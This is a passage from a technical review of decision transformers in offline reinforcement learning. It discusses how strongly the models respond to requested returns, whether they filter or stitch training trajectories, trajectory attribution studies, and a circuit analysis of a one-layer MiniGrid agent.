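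The improvement is large on medium-replay data, and the redesigned model learned from the same trajectories with the same loss as the standard network. The data could therefore support a stronger response to the requested return than the standard network learned.

Tanaka and colleagues then removed parts of the redesign. The table shows the remaining error on medium-replay data as a fraction of the standard model's error.

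| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full redesign | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Stepwise component only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sequence component only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Sequence component without the learned scaling λ | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The last row is evidence against their explanation. In that version, the added layer attends only to return tokens by construction, yet 74 to 99 per cent of the error remains. On Atari, the same version left 72 to 86 per cent of the error in three games and 26 per cent in Qbert. The stepwise component, which uses no attention, removed more of the error on all four robots.

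One possible reason is that the stepwise component multiplies features of the state by numbers that depend on the return. The same feature can then push the action in different directions under different requests, as a return-dependent rule requires. An attention head only adds a return vector to the state's vector, so the two have to interact later in the network.

Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. Decision ConvFormer, which replaces attention with convolution, has no attention weights to misallocate, yet its error on the ant with medium-replay data was 21.5, about as large as the standard model's 23.2.

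### Whether old returns get in the way

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues against including earlier returns-to-go in the context window. The argument rests on the assumptions that past rewards add no information beyond the observations and actions, and that the user updates the requested return using only what the network can observe, as in the usual method of subtracting each reward received.

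The paper lists cases where these assumptions fail or where old returns could still help. In some tasks, rewards carry information about a hidden state. In others, two nearly identical images lead to very different rewards, and seeing the rewards helps the network learn to tell the images apart. An outside party might also change the goal for reasons the network cannot observe.

The theory does not fully match a decision transformer in two other ways. It assumes a summary of the entire history, but the network sees only the steps in its context window. It also describes the information needed to choose the best action, but the network learns to predict what a mixture of recorded agents did.

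The proposed model sends only observations and actions through the transformer, which shortens the input from three tokens per step to two. A single linear layer turns the latest return-to-go into a scale and a shift for each entry of the final vector, and a small network predicts the action from the scaled and shifted vector. The average score over nine robot datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Almost half of the total gain came from one dataset, Hopper with medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

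Another experiment kept the standard architecture but masked every return token except the latest. This more direct test of the redundancy claim changed scores by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Old returns were therefore unnecessary on these tasks, as the theory predicts, but they did little harm. Most of the improvement must come from other changes, such as the way the latest return enters the network.

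The same caution applies to the paper's attention maps. Averaged over the first 1,000 steps of play, the standard model's attention was scattered across the window, while the new model's was concentrated on recent steps. The paper's explanation is that removing the returns lets the network allocate attention more efficiently. But it doesn't show the masked model's attention, so readers cannot separate the effect of removing old returns from that of the new conditioning layer.

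The standard, masked and decoupled models all scored 0.93 on the number puzzle 2048. The reward comes only when the player makes a 128 tile, so the return-to-go is constant until then and earlier returns add no information.

The decoupled model's transformer layers never receive the requested return, so any search or lookup in those layers would have to run without it. Only the last few operations can use the request to select an action. Good scores on these benchmarks evidently do not require the request to guide a long internal computation. But the standard model may work differently, and the paper reports no sweep of target returns, so it does not show how closely the decoupled model follows intermediate requests.

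### Training the network to respond

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) trains the network to respond more strongly to the requested return. Its method, Q-Align DT, takes a recorded window and adds the same amount to every return-to-go, leaving the states and actions unchanged. The network predicts actions for both the original and the shifted window, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each predicted action. If the higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, the training loss includes a penalty equal to the difference.

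The shifts are random and usually very large. In Hopper their standard deviation is 10,000, while the reference scores for a random and an expert policy differ by about 3,250. The method therefore mostly teaches the network to respond in the right direction to extreme changes. The critic also learns during training, partly from actions that the network predicts when the requested return is raised, so that its estimates cover behaviour better than the data's average.

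One test of how well a model follows requests raises the target return in steps of 100, from a random policy's score to an expert's, with 30 episodes at each target. Scores are rescaled so that this range runs from 0 to 100, and the test measures the root-mean-square gap between the target and the average achieved score. Over nine datasets, the gap was 21.4 for the standard decision transformer, 18.6 for the redesign by Tanaka and colleagues, and 9.0 for Q-Align DT.

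Two other methods that use a critic to push actions towards high values earned high scores but had gaps of 34.2 and 32.8, worse than the standard model. A network trained to maximise value tends to earn a high return even when the user asks for a low one. Only a close match between the requested and earned returns, not a high score, therefore shows that the request affects the actions.

The paper reports that the standard model is almost insensitive to the requested return on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had found a nearly perfect match. Part of the disagreement comes from the range of targets, which in the 2026 sweep goes up to expert returns even for models trained on much weaker agents' data. With medium-replay data, the standard model's published score is 36.6. A policy that matched every target up to 36.6 and stayed there for higher ones would have a gap of about 29.1, and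 a policy that always scored 36.6 would have a gap of about 31.8. The standard model's gap was 30.9, so it is hard to tell from the gap whether the model follows feasible requests or ignores them.

The range of targets may also explain an odd result for the redesign by Tanaka and colleagues. On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, its error was 1.8 in their own test, but its gap was 50.2 in the 2026 test, a larger gap than if it had ignored the request. The redesign may fail when the target is far above any return in the data. On the other eight datasets, it followed requests more closely than the standard model, which supports the original finding.

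On HalfCheetah, where the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, the robot ran faster when Q-Align DT was given a higher requested return. This shows that one network can learn a graded response to the request. It is weak evidence about value estimates inside an ordinary decision transformer, because a separate critic produced the estimates that shaped this response.

### From attention to influence

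Tanaka and colleagues have good behavioural evidence that their standard ant model responded weakly to the requested return, since the ant's behaviour did not change when its return-to-go passed zero. Their attention weights are much weaker evidence of the cause, because a token's effect on the action also depends on the size and direction of the vector it contributes.

Suppose an attention head gives the return token a weight of 0.05. At full weight, the token's vector would add −20 to the logit difference between two actions for a low request and +20 for a high one. If the weight stays the same, switching from the low request to the high one moves the logit difference by 0.05 × 40, or 2.0, which is close to the 2.20 required in the earlier example with actions L and R. Even if the state tokens hold the other 95 per cent of the weight, they contribute nothing to this change, because their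 vectors are the same in both runs.

Later layers can also amplify a small difference in the residual stream, and they may receive information about the return from tokens that are not returns. After the first layer, the vector at an earlier state token can contain information about the return-to-go at that step. A second-layer head that attends to this state token can pick up that information, although an attention map would show this as attention to a state. The standard locomotion model has three layers, and Tanaka and colleagues examined only the first.

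Averaging attention over an episode can hide the steps where the requested return matters. If a return token receives 1 per cent of the attention on 950 steps and 50 per cent on the other 50, its average is about 3.5 per cent. In the six-square grid, the request matters only at Start and A, because the other squares offer no choice. A robot might likewise need the request mainly at the start of an episode, before its recent movements show what kind of policy is in control.

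A better measurement is the change in the logit difference when only the requested return changes. The experimenter takes a recorded window, keeps every state and action fixed, and runs the network with requests g and g′:

effect = [logit(R) − logit(L)] at g′ − [logit(R) − logit(L)] at g

This measurement includes the requested return's effect through every route in the network, whatever the attention weights. For a robot with continuous actions, the equivalent is the change in the predicted action relative to the usual spread of actions in the data. The results should cover individual states as well as the average, and the requests should include returns that followed similar states in the data.

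Raising only the latest return-to-go changes the requested return, but it also changes the reward that the window implies for the previous step. Adding the same amount to every return-to-go in the window, as Q-Align DT does in training, changes the request without changing the implied rewards.

The change in logit difference measures the network's response at a single decision, whereas a target-return sweep measures how well a user can control the whole episode. The two can differ because each action changes the next state and each reward changes the next requested return. A tiny change in every action could add up to a large difference in return over hundreds of steps, while a large change in one action could leave the return the same if both routes are equally good.

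Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tanaka and colleagues report this change, although their Atari models produce a logit for every action. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* reports scores and average attention. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* comes closest, because it compares the actions predicted for the same window under two requested returns during training. But it uses the comparison only to calculate a penalty from the critic's estimates, and it measures alignment from the returns of complete episodes.

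## Whether the model retrieves, filters or recombines training trajectories

A decision transformer might choose actions by relying on particular training trajectories, and its abilities would then depend closely on what those trajectories contain. Measuring how strongly its actions depend on the requested return does not show whether it does this. Researchers can test for it without examining the network's internals, by changing the training data or by setting tasks that no single recorded trajectory solves.

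### Three meanings of lookup

"Lookup" can mean that the network copies one recorded trajectory action by action. If it does, the paths it produces should be pieces of the training data.

Lookup can also mean filtering, where the network acts as if it had trained only on the high-return part of the data. Such a network should perform about as well as behaviour cloning trained on that part.

Averaging is the loosest meaning. For each action, the network would add up the recorded steps that took it, giving more weight to steps with a similar state and return:

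P(a | s, g) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a] / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of recorded step i, and 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if that step's action was a and 0 otherwise. Suppose only three steps are close enough to matter. Two went right, with weights 0.6 and 0.3, and one went left, with weight 0.5. The probability of going right is then 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, and no single trajectory determines it.

With unlimited data and ever closer neighbours, this average approaches the ideal policy from Bayes' rule, so averaging is hard to recognise where data are plentiful. A nearest-neighbour predictor would be most useful as a comparison in states with little data, where the closest records favour one action and the wider trend in the data favours another. The result would also depend on how similarity is measured. Compared by pixels, two frames of Breakout may be nearly identical yet require opposite moves because the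 ball is in a different position. Measuring similarity with the network's own activations would make almost any network look like an averager, because similar activations lead to similar actions in almost all networks.

### Cloning only the best trajectories

Chen and colleagues tested filtering in 2021 with a method they call percentile behaviour cloning. They sorted the recorded steps by their episode's return, kept the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent, and trained a network with no return input to imitate them. The table shows scores for medium-replay robot data, where 100 is an expert's score, and for Atari games, where 100 is a professional player's. Reacher is a goal-reaching task with sparse rewards.

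| Task | Decision transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 |
| Hopper | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Walker | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| Reacher | 18.0 | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
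| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, filtering explains most of the decision transformer's advantage over ordinary cloning. Cloning the best 10 per cent of episodes did better than the decision transformer on three of the four tasks and worse on Hopper. Chen and colleagues also used medium data from the same tasks. Over all eight datasets, cloning the best 10 per cent averaged 56.7. The decision transformer's scores average 54.9, although the paper reports 56.1. The medium data are a weak test of filtering, because one agent produced all of them and the best episodes differ little from the rest. On HalfCheetah, for example, the decision transformer and all the clones scored between 42.6 and 43.1.

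In the Atari experiments, by contrast, cloning the whole dataset beat cloning any of the filtered subsets in all four games. The dataset has only 500,000 steps, so the best 10 per cent leaves 50,000 from which to learn both how to read the screen and how to play. The decision transformer beat cloning the whole dataset in three of the games, though its Breakout score varied by about 98 points between runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that it generalises better by using all the trajectories, even those with returns far from the target.

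This rules out the idea that training a decision transformer is equivalent to discarding the poor trajectories, but the model could still filter at test time. Poor games could teach the network to recognise the ball and the paddle, while a high requested return makes it imitate only the best games. The robot comparison is also confounded by architecture, because the robot clones were simple feedforward networks, which Chen and colleagues found stronger than transformers for cloning. The Atari clones had the decision transformer's architecture.

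Another of their tasks, Key-to-Door, has only two possible returns. An agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward of 1 at a door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1 per cent of the time, so 1,000 trajectories would contain about 31 successes. With that much data, the decision transformer succeeded in 71.8 per cent of episodes and a policy cloned from the successful trajectories in 69.9 per cent. With 10,000 trajectories, the figures were 94.6 and 95.1 per cent. Bayes' rule predicts this tie, because when the only returns are 0 and 1, the ideal policy for a requested return of 1 is the one that imitates the successful episodes. A network could reach that policy by filtering or by estimating the probability of success after each action, so the tie is not evidence for either.

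### Two trajectories that meet

Recombination, which the literature calls stitching, would let a network produce trajectories that are not in the recorded data. Suppose two trajectories in the data pass through the same middle state, M.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| X, M, Low | 5, 0 | 5 |
| Y, M, High | 0, 4 | 4 |

An agent that starts at X could earn 9 by going to M and then to High, though no recorded trajectory does this. A method that learns values by bootstrapping finds this route from the individual transitions. The best value at M is 4, so the best value at X is 5 + 4 = 9. Copying the trajectory that starts at X earns only 5, and so does imitating the better of the two trajectories.

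A decision transformer's result depends on the request and on the window. If the user requests 5 at X, the agent collects 5 and the request at M falls to 0, which matches the move to Low. If the user requests 9, the request at M is 4, which matches the move to High. A network given only the current state and request could therefore recombine the two trajectories. But a decision transformer also has X in its window, and in the data every trajectory from X through M continued to Low. The combination of X, M and a return-to-go of 4 never occurs in training, so the loss doesn't determine the network's output for it.

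### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues' best-known example of recombination is a search for the shortest path through a graph. They generated 1,000 ten-step random walks on a fixed graph with 20 nodes. The reward at each step was 0 at the goal and −1 anywhere else, so a higher return meant a shorter path. The trained model reached the goal in far fewer steps than the random walks, and its path lengths were close to optimal.

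Most of the generated paths needed no recombination. Chen and colleagues report that 15.8 per cent were new and the rest were segments of recorded walks. The walks contain about 10,000 steps, or 500 from each node on average. If each node has about two outgoing edges, as the graph's sparsity setting suggests, a random walker follows a given three-step path on one in eight visits to its first node. By this rough estimate, the data would contain dozens of copies of a typical short path, and a model could find it by imitating the walks that reached the goal fastest.

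Even the new paths are not strong evidence of planning. A clone of the random walker that used only the current node would also produce walks that are absent from the data. The new paths matter because the overall result was so good, but that result was helped by a way of setting targets that a standard decision transformer lacks. As described earlier, the targets combined the model's own return predictions with a preference for short paths, which gave a path of k steps a weight proportional to (11 − k)¹⁰. A three-step path therefore had (8/5)¹⁰, or about 110, times the weight of a six-step path, enough to outweigh a large difference in predicted probability.

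In the example with X and M, a model used in this way would predict possible returns of 0 and 4 at M, and a preference for high returns would select 4, whatever the agent had requested at X. Much of the recombination can thus come from how the experimenter resets the request, while the part of the network that predicts actions only imitates.

### Resetting the request

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. The paper starts from the usual coverage and consistency conditions on requests, under which an ideal policy in a deterministic task can do no better than the best recorded trajectory. Its example has one state, three steps and three recorded trajectories with returns of 80, 81 and 75. The best allowed request, 81, produces the same action three times, but switching to a different action after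 the first step would earn more.

Their method, R²CSL, trains the action predictor as before but no longer lowers the request by each reward received. At each step, it sets the request to the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state at that step. If there are few states, the user can look this number up in the data. Otherwise, a separate model estimates it by expectile or quantile regression, which fit the upper part of the return distribution instead of its mean. At M, the request would be 4 whatever happened before, and the agent would go to High.

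Liu and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as any policy that follows the usual conditions. The guarantee can hold only where chance has little effect on outcomes. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, for example, requesting the highest recorded return, 5, produces the gamble. Liu and colleagues also report that R²CSL outperformed the decision transformer on a simulated point mass and on standard robot and maze tasks.

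The method can still miss the best route. Suppose a third trajectory leaves X by a direct exit with a reward of 6. The highest recorded return from X is now 6, so the agent takes the exit and never reaches M, where it could have completed a route with a return of 9. Liu and colleagues address this with a version that searches for the best return over several steps, and they prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy the data support.

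They also describe two earlier attempts to make decision transformers recombine trajectories, both of which had some success in experiments. Q-learning Decision Transformer, by Yamagata and colleagues, first trains an ordinary value function, then uses it to relabel the returns in the data and trains a decision transformer on the new labels. The label at X on the way to M would rise from 5 to 9. The separate value function does the recombining, so a good score doesn't show whether the transformer itself computes values.

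Elastic Decision Transformer, by Wu and colleagues, changes the length of the history at test time to discard unhelpful past steps. At M, dropping X from the window would remove the evidence that the agent is on a trajectory ending at Low. This fits the idea that a decision transformer uses its window to identify which recorded agent it is imitating. A long window would then help it stay on a good trajectory but make it harder to switch to a better one.

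### Starts and goals that never occur together

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) tests recombination more strictly. It separates three abilities that researchers call stitching: preferring a rare good path to a common bad one, improving a policy repeatedly without new data, and connecting two states that never appear in the same trajectory. Its experiments concern the third ability.

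More data of the same kind cannot supply the missing pairs of starts and goals. If one agent only travels from X through M to Low and another only from Y through M to High, no trajectory will contain both X and High, however many are collected. Yet a policy cloned from both agents that conditions only on the current state will sometimes go from X to High, because it mixes their moves at M. The distribution of start-goal pairs therefore differs between training and test, and a low training loss does not guarantee good performance on the new pairs.

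Ghugare and colleagues found that the standard maze datasets rarely test whether a model can recombine trajectories, because most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occur together in the data. They made new datasets for six mazes, collecting the data with agents that each stayed within their own region. At test time, the agent had to travel from one region to another. They tested a decision transformer and RvS, a simpler feedforward network, and gave both a goal location instead of a return.

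Both networks performed poorly on the unseen pairs. Neither ten times as much data (10 million transitions) nor more layers made much difference to the decision transformer. It occasionally succeeded, which Ghugare and colleagues attribute to accidental regularities in the data.

They then changed the training examples. For some recorded steps, they found another trajectory that passed close to the original goal and replaced the goal with a later state from that trajectory. A step from X with M as its goal could become one with High as its goal. This improved both networks on five of the six mazes. The training loss stayed the same, so at least part of the failure came from missing combinations in the data. The architecture can represent the joined routes when training includes them.

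These results involve goals rather than returns, so they apply only indirectly to ordinary decision transformers. Another test, which did use returns, takes place in a simulated room where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each of two keys. Each agent that produced the training data collected only one key. At test time, the network is asked for a return of 2, which requires collecting both keys. No training trajectory has a return of 2, so a network could fail either because it cannot join the two behaviours or because it never learned what a request for 2 means.

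### Values without recombination

Failure to recombine is evidence against some value mechanisms but not others. When the direct exit from X is included, going to M has three possible values. Its recorded return is 5. If an agent at M chose between Low and High at random, the value would be 5 + 2 = 7. If it always chose High, the value would be 9. The direct exit is worth 6, so a network that compared actions by their recorded returns would take the exit and fail to recombine, even though it used values to choose.

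Such a failure is therefore evidence against a mechanism that computes the best achievable value or searches through individual transitions. The network may still estimate the returns that followed each action in the data, and contain other value estimates that never affect its choices.

Experiments on networks that certainly contain values support this caution. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained some critics by bootstrapping and others on the outcomes of complete trajectories. Agents chose actions with probabilities based on the critics' value estimates. In one task, the agents learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of a 6×6 board and were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the bootstrapping agent almost always succeeded, while two agents that learned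 from complete trajectories did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the bootstrapping agent never succeeded.

An agent can choose actions by value and still fail to recombine training trajectories, partly because its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. For example, an agent could carry one box ahead of the others and create an arrangement absent from its training data.

Success does not show which mechanism a model uses either. In another task, agents learned to move two of three boxes to their targets and then had to move all three. Agents that learned from complete trajectories also did well, with one exception that Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute to poor exploration. Larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of learning. By contrast, the decision transformers in the maze tests did not improve with more layers, but they learned from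 fixed datasets with deliberate gaps, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents gathered 500 million transitions of their own.

### Removing training trajectories

A more direct way to link a decision to the data is to remove some trajectories, retrain, and see whether the decision changes. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) did this with groups of trajectories in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, because retraining without each one separately would take too much computation.

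Deshmukh and colleagues ran each trajectory through a sequence model and averaged the output vectors into one. They grouped similar trajectory vectors with a clustering algorithm that also set the number of clusters. For each cluster, they trained a new agent on all the data except that cluster, keeping the initial weights and settings the same. To explain a decision in a given state, they looked for the new agents whose actions differed most from the original agent's. If several qualified, they chose the cluster whose removal had changed the dataset least, measured by a distance between summary vectors of the full and reduced data.

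Deshmukh and colleagues used a decision transformer only as the sequence model for the game Seaquest. Its vectors separated 30-step pieces of play into groups such as filling up with oxygen, fighting near the surface and losing the submarine. The model's outputs therefore carry information about these behaviours, but the agents whose decisions the researchers explained used other methods, most of them based on value learning. The table shows how the estimated value of the initial state changed after each removal.

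| Task | Full data | After removing one cluster | Agents above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.306 | 0.286 to 0.306 | 0 of 10 |
| Seaquest | 86.0 | 3.0 to 89.2 | 2 of 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 131.5 | 83.6 to 138.8 | 3 of 10 |
| Breakout | 1.46 | 1.17 to 1.51 | 2 of 11 |

Removing one Seaquest cluster reduced the estimate from 86.0 to 3.0, so that cluster clearly mattered to training. But the paper claims that the original agent matched or outperformed all the others in the grid, Seaquest and HalfCheetah environments, and its figures contradict this for Seaquest and HalfCheetah.

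The effects on individual decisions are harder to interpret. Removing a cluster changed the action in 2 to 14 per cent of states in the grid and in 90 to 94 per cent of states in Seaquest. Changes as uniform as those in Seaquest could reflect unstable training more than the content of the clusters. A comparison with agents retrained on the full data from different starting weights would help to separate the two explanations. The paper also reports that a second learning algorithm gave similar attributions in Seaquest. However, the proportions of changed actions for the two algorithms are identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters, which is very unlikely for separately trained agents and suggests an error.

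Two groups re-examined the method. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) set out to verify its main claims, including that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value of the initial state. In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments and judged the method effective, though people found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex tasks. Another difficulty is that long trajectories can contain several distinct behaviours. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore attribute actions to shorter segments.

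Even perfectly reliable attribution would not show that an agent retrieves trajectories when it acts. In one grid example, Deshmukh and colleagues traced a move partly to trajectories far from the agent's current square. Value learning can explain this, because a distant reward changes the value estimates for the squares that lead to it. A lookup based on similar states would be less likely to use those trajectories.

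The simplest return-dependent rule stores only two numbers and retrieves no recorded visits, but its decisions still depend on the visits it was fitted to. In the earlier example with actions L and R, 100 of the recorded visits that returned 1 took R and 80 took L. The fitted rule has a logit difference of −1.97 + 2.20 × g, so it slightly favours R when the requested return g is 1. If an experimenter removes 50 of the successful visits that took R and refits the rule, the coefficient of g falls from 2.20 to 1.50, and the rule favours L for the same request.

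## Circuit analysis of a one-layer decision transformer

A return-dependent rule that fits some data can be written in one line of algebra, but that does not show that training produces such rules. Some of the most direct evidence that it does comes from a one-layer decision transformer that Joseph Bloom trained in 2023, on a project Paul Colognese suggested. Bloom also built an app that let him play a simple game himself while watching how much each part of the network contributed to its top-ranked move.

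### The game and the data

The game is Dynamic Obstacles, one of the small grid worlds in the MiniGrid library. An agent in a walled room tries to reach a green goal square in the corner while obstacles move around at random. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. According to Farama's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official description of the game, reaching the goal earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

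Hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and running out of time earns 0. In Bloom's account, walking into a wall also earns −1.

All the reward arrives at the final step, so the return-to-go is the same throughout an episode. Bloom cut episodes off at 300 steps. If the reward formula uses that limit, a return of 0.90 means the agent reached the goal in about 33 steps. A return of 1 is impossible because every step lowers the reward.

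The training data came from an agent that learned the game by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method. Bloom saved trajectories throughout the agent's training, so they include collisions and timeouts as well as quick successes. He would have preferred to sample from separate agents of varying quality, but using one agent's training run was faster. The transformer trained on these trajectories tends to move clockwise around the room. In his replies to readers, Bloom says this is probably because the PPO agent happened to succeed that way early on and kept doing it.

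One reader described a cleaner design, in which they trained a similar model on FrozenLake using a mixture of a skilled agent's moves and random ones. Given a target return of 1, the model chose the skilled agent's moves, and given 0, it chose all moves about equally. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this, because nearly all the failures came from random play.

### A network that is almost a sum

Bloom trained networks with zero, one or two layers, widths of 32, 64 or 128, two or four attention heads, and windows of one, three or nine steps. The network that most reliably performed well had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a one-step window. It chooses each action from the current view, the requested return and the time step. Because it has no memory of earlier views, it cannot detect which way an obstacle has been moving.

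Bloom made the network easier to analyse by removing layer normalisation and the tanh functions that the original design applied to its inputs. What remains at the state token, just before the network scores the actions, is a plain sum. The logit difference between forward and right therefore splits into separate contributions:

forward − right = state and time embeddings + head 0 + head 1 + MLP

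He measured each component's contribution by taking the dot product of its output with the forward-minus-right direction, which is the difference between the output weights for the two actions. A positive result means the component raises the score for moving forward relative to turning right. This comparison leaves out the left turn, but the scores for left and right rose and fell together closely enough for him to use it as a measure of moving forward versus turning in general.

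The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. The MLP's input at the state token includes the heads' outputs, so changing a head can also change the MLP's contribution.

### Three behaviours

Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of requested returns. Plotted against the requested return, the achieved return forms an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line a perfectly calibrated model would give. The agent reliably fails when the requested return is −1, usually survives the whole episode when it is 0, and reliably reaches the goal when it is near 1. The table shows the agent's behavior at three requested returns.

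| Square ahead | Request −1 | Request 0 | Request 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Obstacle | Does not avoid | Avoids | Avoids |
| Goal | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

The poor calibration between these points has two causes. No training episode had a return between −1 and 0, so the loss does not determine what the network does there. Low positive returns are possible but rare in the data, and an agent asked for 0.3 earns closer to 0.8. With a 300-step limit, 0.3 corresponds to about 233 steps and 0.8 to about 67, so to earn 0.3 an agent would have to dodge obstacles for most of the episode before entering the goal.

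Bloom first argued that randomly moving obstacles make it hard to finish in a precise number of steps. A reader objected that an agent could still take the right number of steps on average, finishing in 10 to 18 when the request implied 14. Bloom agreed that this might hold with unlimited data, but suggested that the sparse data gave too weak a signal, and that finishing at the wrong time probably adds little to the network's loss compared with failing when it should succeed.

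Turning away from a wall when asked for a return of −1 is consistent with Bayes' rule if the recorded agent seldom walked into walls, even though doing so is an easy way to earn −1. Suppose that, facing a wall, the agent moved forward 1 per cent of the time, and that 20 per cent of all episodes passing through that state ended in −1. The ideal policy for a request of −1 would then move forward with probability 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent, so it would still usually turn away.

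### What the view contributes directly

The state embedding adds to the network's action scores before any information about the requested return arrives, so part of the scoring does not depend on that return. Bloom found that the embedding mainly detects walls.

The network receives the agent's 7 × 7 view, in which MiniGrid describes each square with three integers, for the object, its colour and whether a door is open. Farama's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the object codes as 1 for empty, 2 for wall, 6 for ball and 8 for goal, and the colour codes as 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey. The obstacles in this game are blue balls, the walls are grey, and empty squares have a colour code of 0. The third integer is always 0 because there are no doors.

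Bloom fed these integers straight into a linear layer. For the square directly in front of the agent, the object code has a weight of 0.27 in the forward-minus-right direction and the colour code has a weight of −0.742. Multiplying the codes by the weights gives that square's direct contribution.

| Square ahead | Calculation | Contribution to forward − right |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 | 0.27 |
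| Wall | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

A wall in the square ahead thus discourages moving forward, the goal mildly encourages it, and an obstacle has almost no effect. Bloom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It covers 2 of the 98 inputs that vary, and some of the others also have large weights. The walls in a room are next to one another and the goal is always in the same corner, so the network can recognise the agent's position in many ways.

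### How the number codes shaped the mechanism

The codes are arbitrary labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities. In the object channel, the code for an obstacle is three-quarters of the code for a goal. If the network learns a negative weight on this channel to avoid obstacles, the same weight discourages approaching the goal even more. Early versions of Bloom's model did this, avoiding both the obstacles and the goal. He fixed the problem by training more often on the last step of each trajectory, where a successful agent enters the goal. An example training command in his documentation sets the probability of sampling from the end to 0.1.

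The colour channel gives the layer a second weight, v, alongside the object weight, w, but two weights cannot set four contributions independently. Discouraging moves into obstacles requires 6w + 2v < 0, and encouraging moves into the goal requires 8w + v > 0. Both hold only if w is positive and v lies between −8w and −3w. Within that range, a wall ahead discourages moving forward more than 3.8 times as strongly as an obstacle does. The learned weights fall just outside the range, which is why the obstacle's contribution is slightly positive.

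Bloom concludes that the encoding directly explains why the model avoids walls so much more strongly than obstacles. Another possible reason is that the direct contribution cannot depend on the requested return. This suits walls, which the agent avoids at every requested return. The response to an obstacle has to change with the request, and the attention heads can determine it if the direct contribution is near zero. A network with a better encoding might still use the direct contribution for walls and the attention heads for obstacles.

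The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each kind of object its own input, set to 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. Each kind of object then has its own weight. Farama's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes an implementation. Bloom repeated the work with what he called "a less nasty encoding" and reported mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. He also used one-hot inputs for the three-layer model in his follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). The integer codes therefore explain the particular weights and the early goal avoidance, but the return-dependent behaviour does not seem to rely on them.

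### From the return token to the action

Bloom found that the learned vector in the return token's embedding has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction and about −0.16 with the right-minus-left direction. If a head copied the embedding unchanged to the state token, requesting a return of 0.90 would add about 1.02 to the preference for moving forward over turning right, and requesting −1 would subtract 1.13. The requested return would have little effect on whether the agent turned left or right.

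But the return reaches the state token only through the two attention heads, which transform whatever they copy. The figure of 1.13 describes the embedding before the heads transform it, so it shows that the embedding is aligned with moving forward, but not how much the requested return changes the action.

Bloom explains head 1 in the most detail. From the state token, a head can attend only to the return token and the state token itself, so any attention one loses goes to the other. For the square ahead, the query-key weights that affect attention to the return token are −0.244 for the object code and −0.217 for the colour code. The output-value weights, which determine how attending to the state changes the forward score, are −0.864 and 0.168 respectively. Bloom's method for the direct contribution also works on these weights, and the table gives the totals.

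| Square ahead | Score for attending to the return | Effect on the forward score when attending to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

When an obstacle appears ahead, the first column is about 1.65 lower than for an empty square, and head 1 shifts its attention from the return to the state. The obstacle's object code in the state then lowers the forward score by up to 4.85, depending on how much attention the state receives. Bloom adds that the head also stops copying the return, which would have favoured moving forward. This last claim is less certain because it relies on the alignment of the embedding before the head transforms it.

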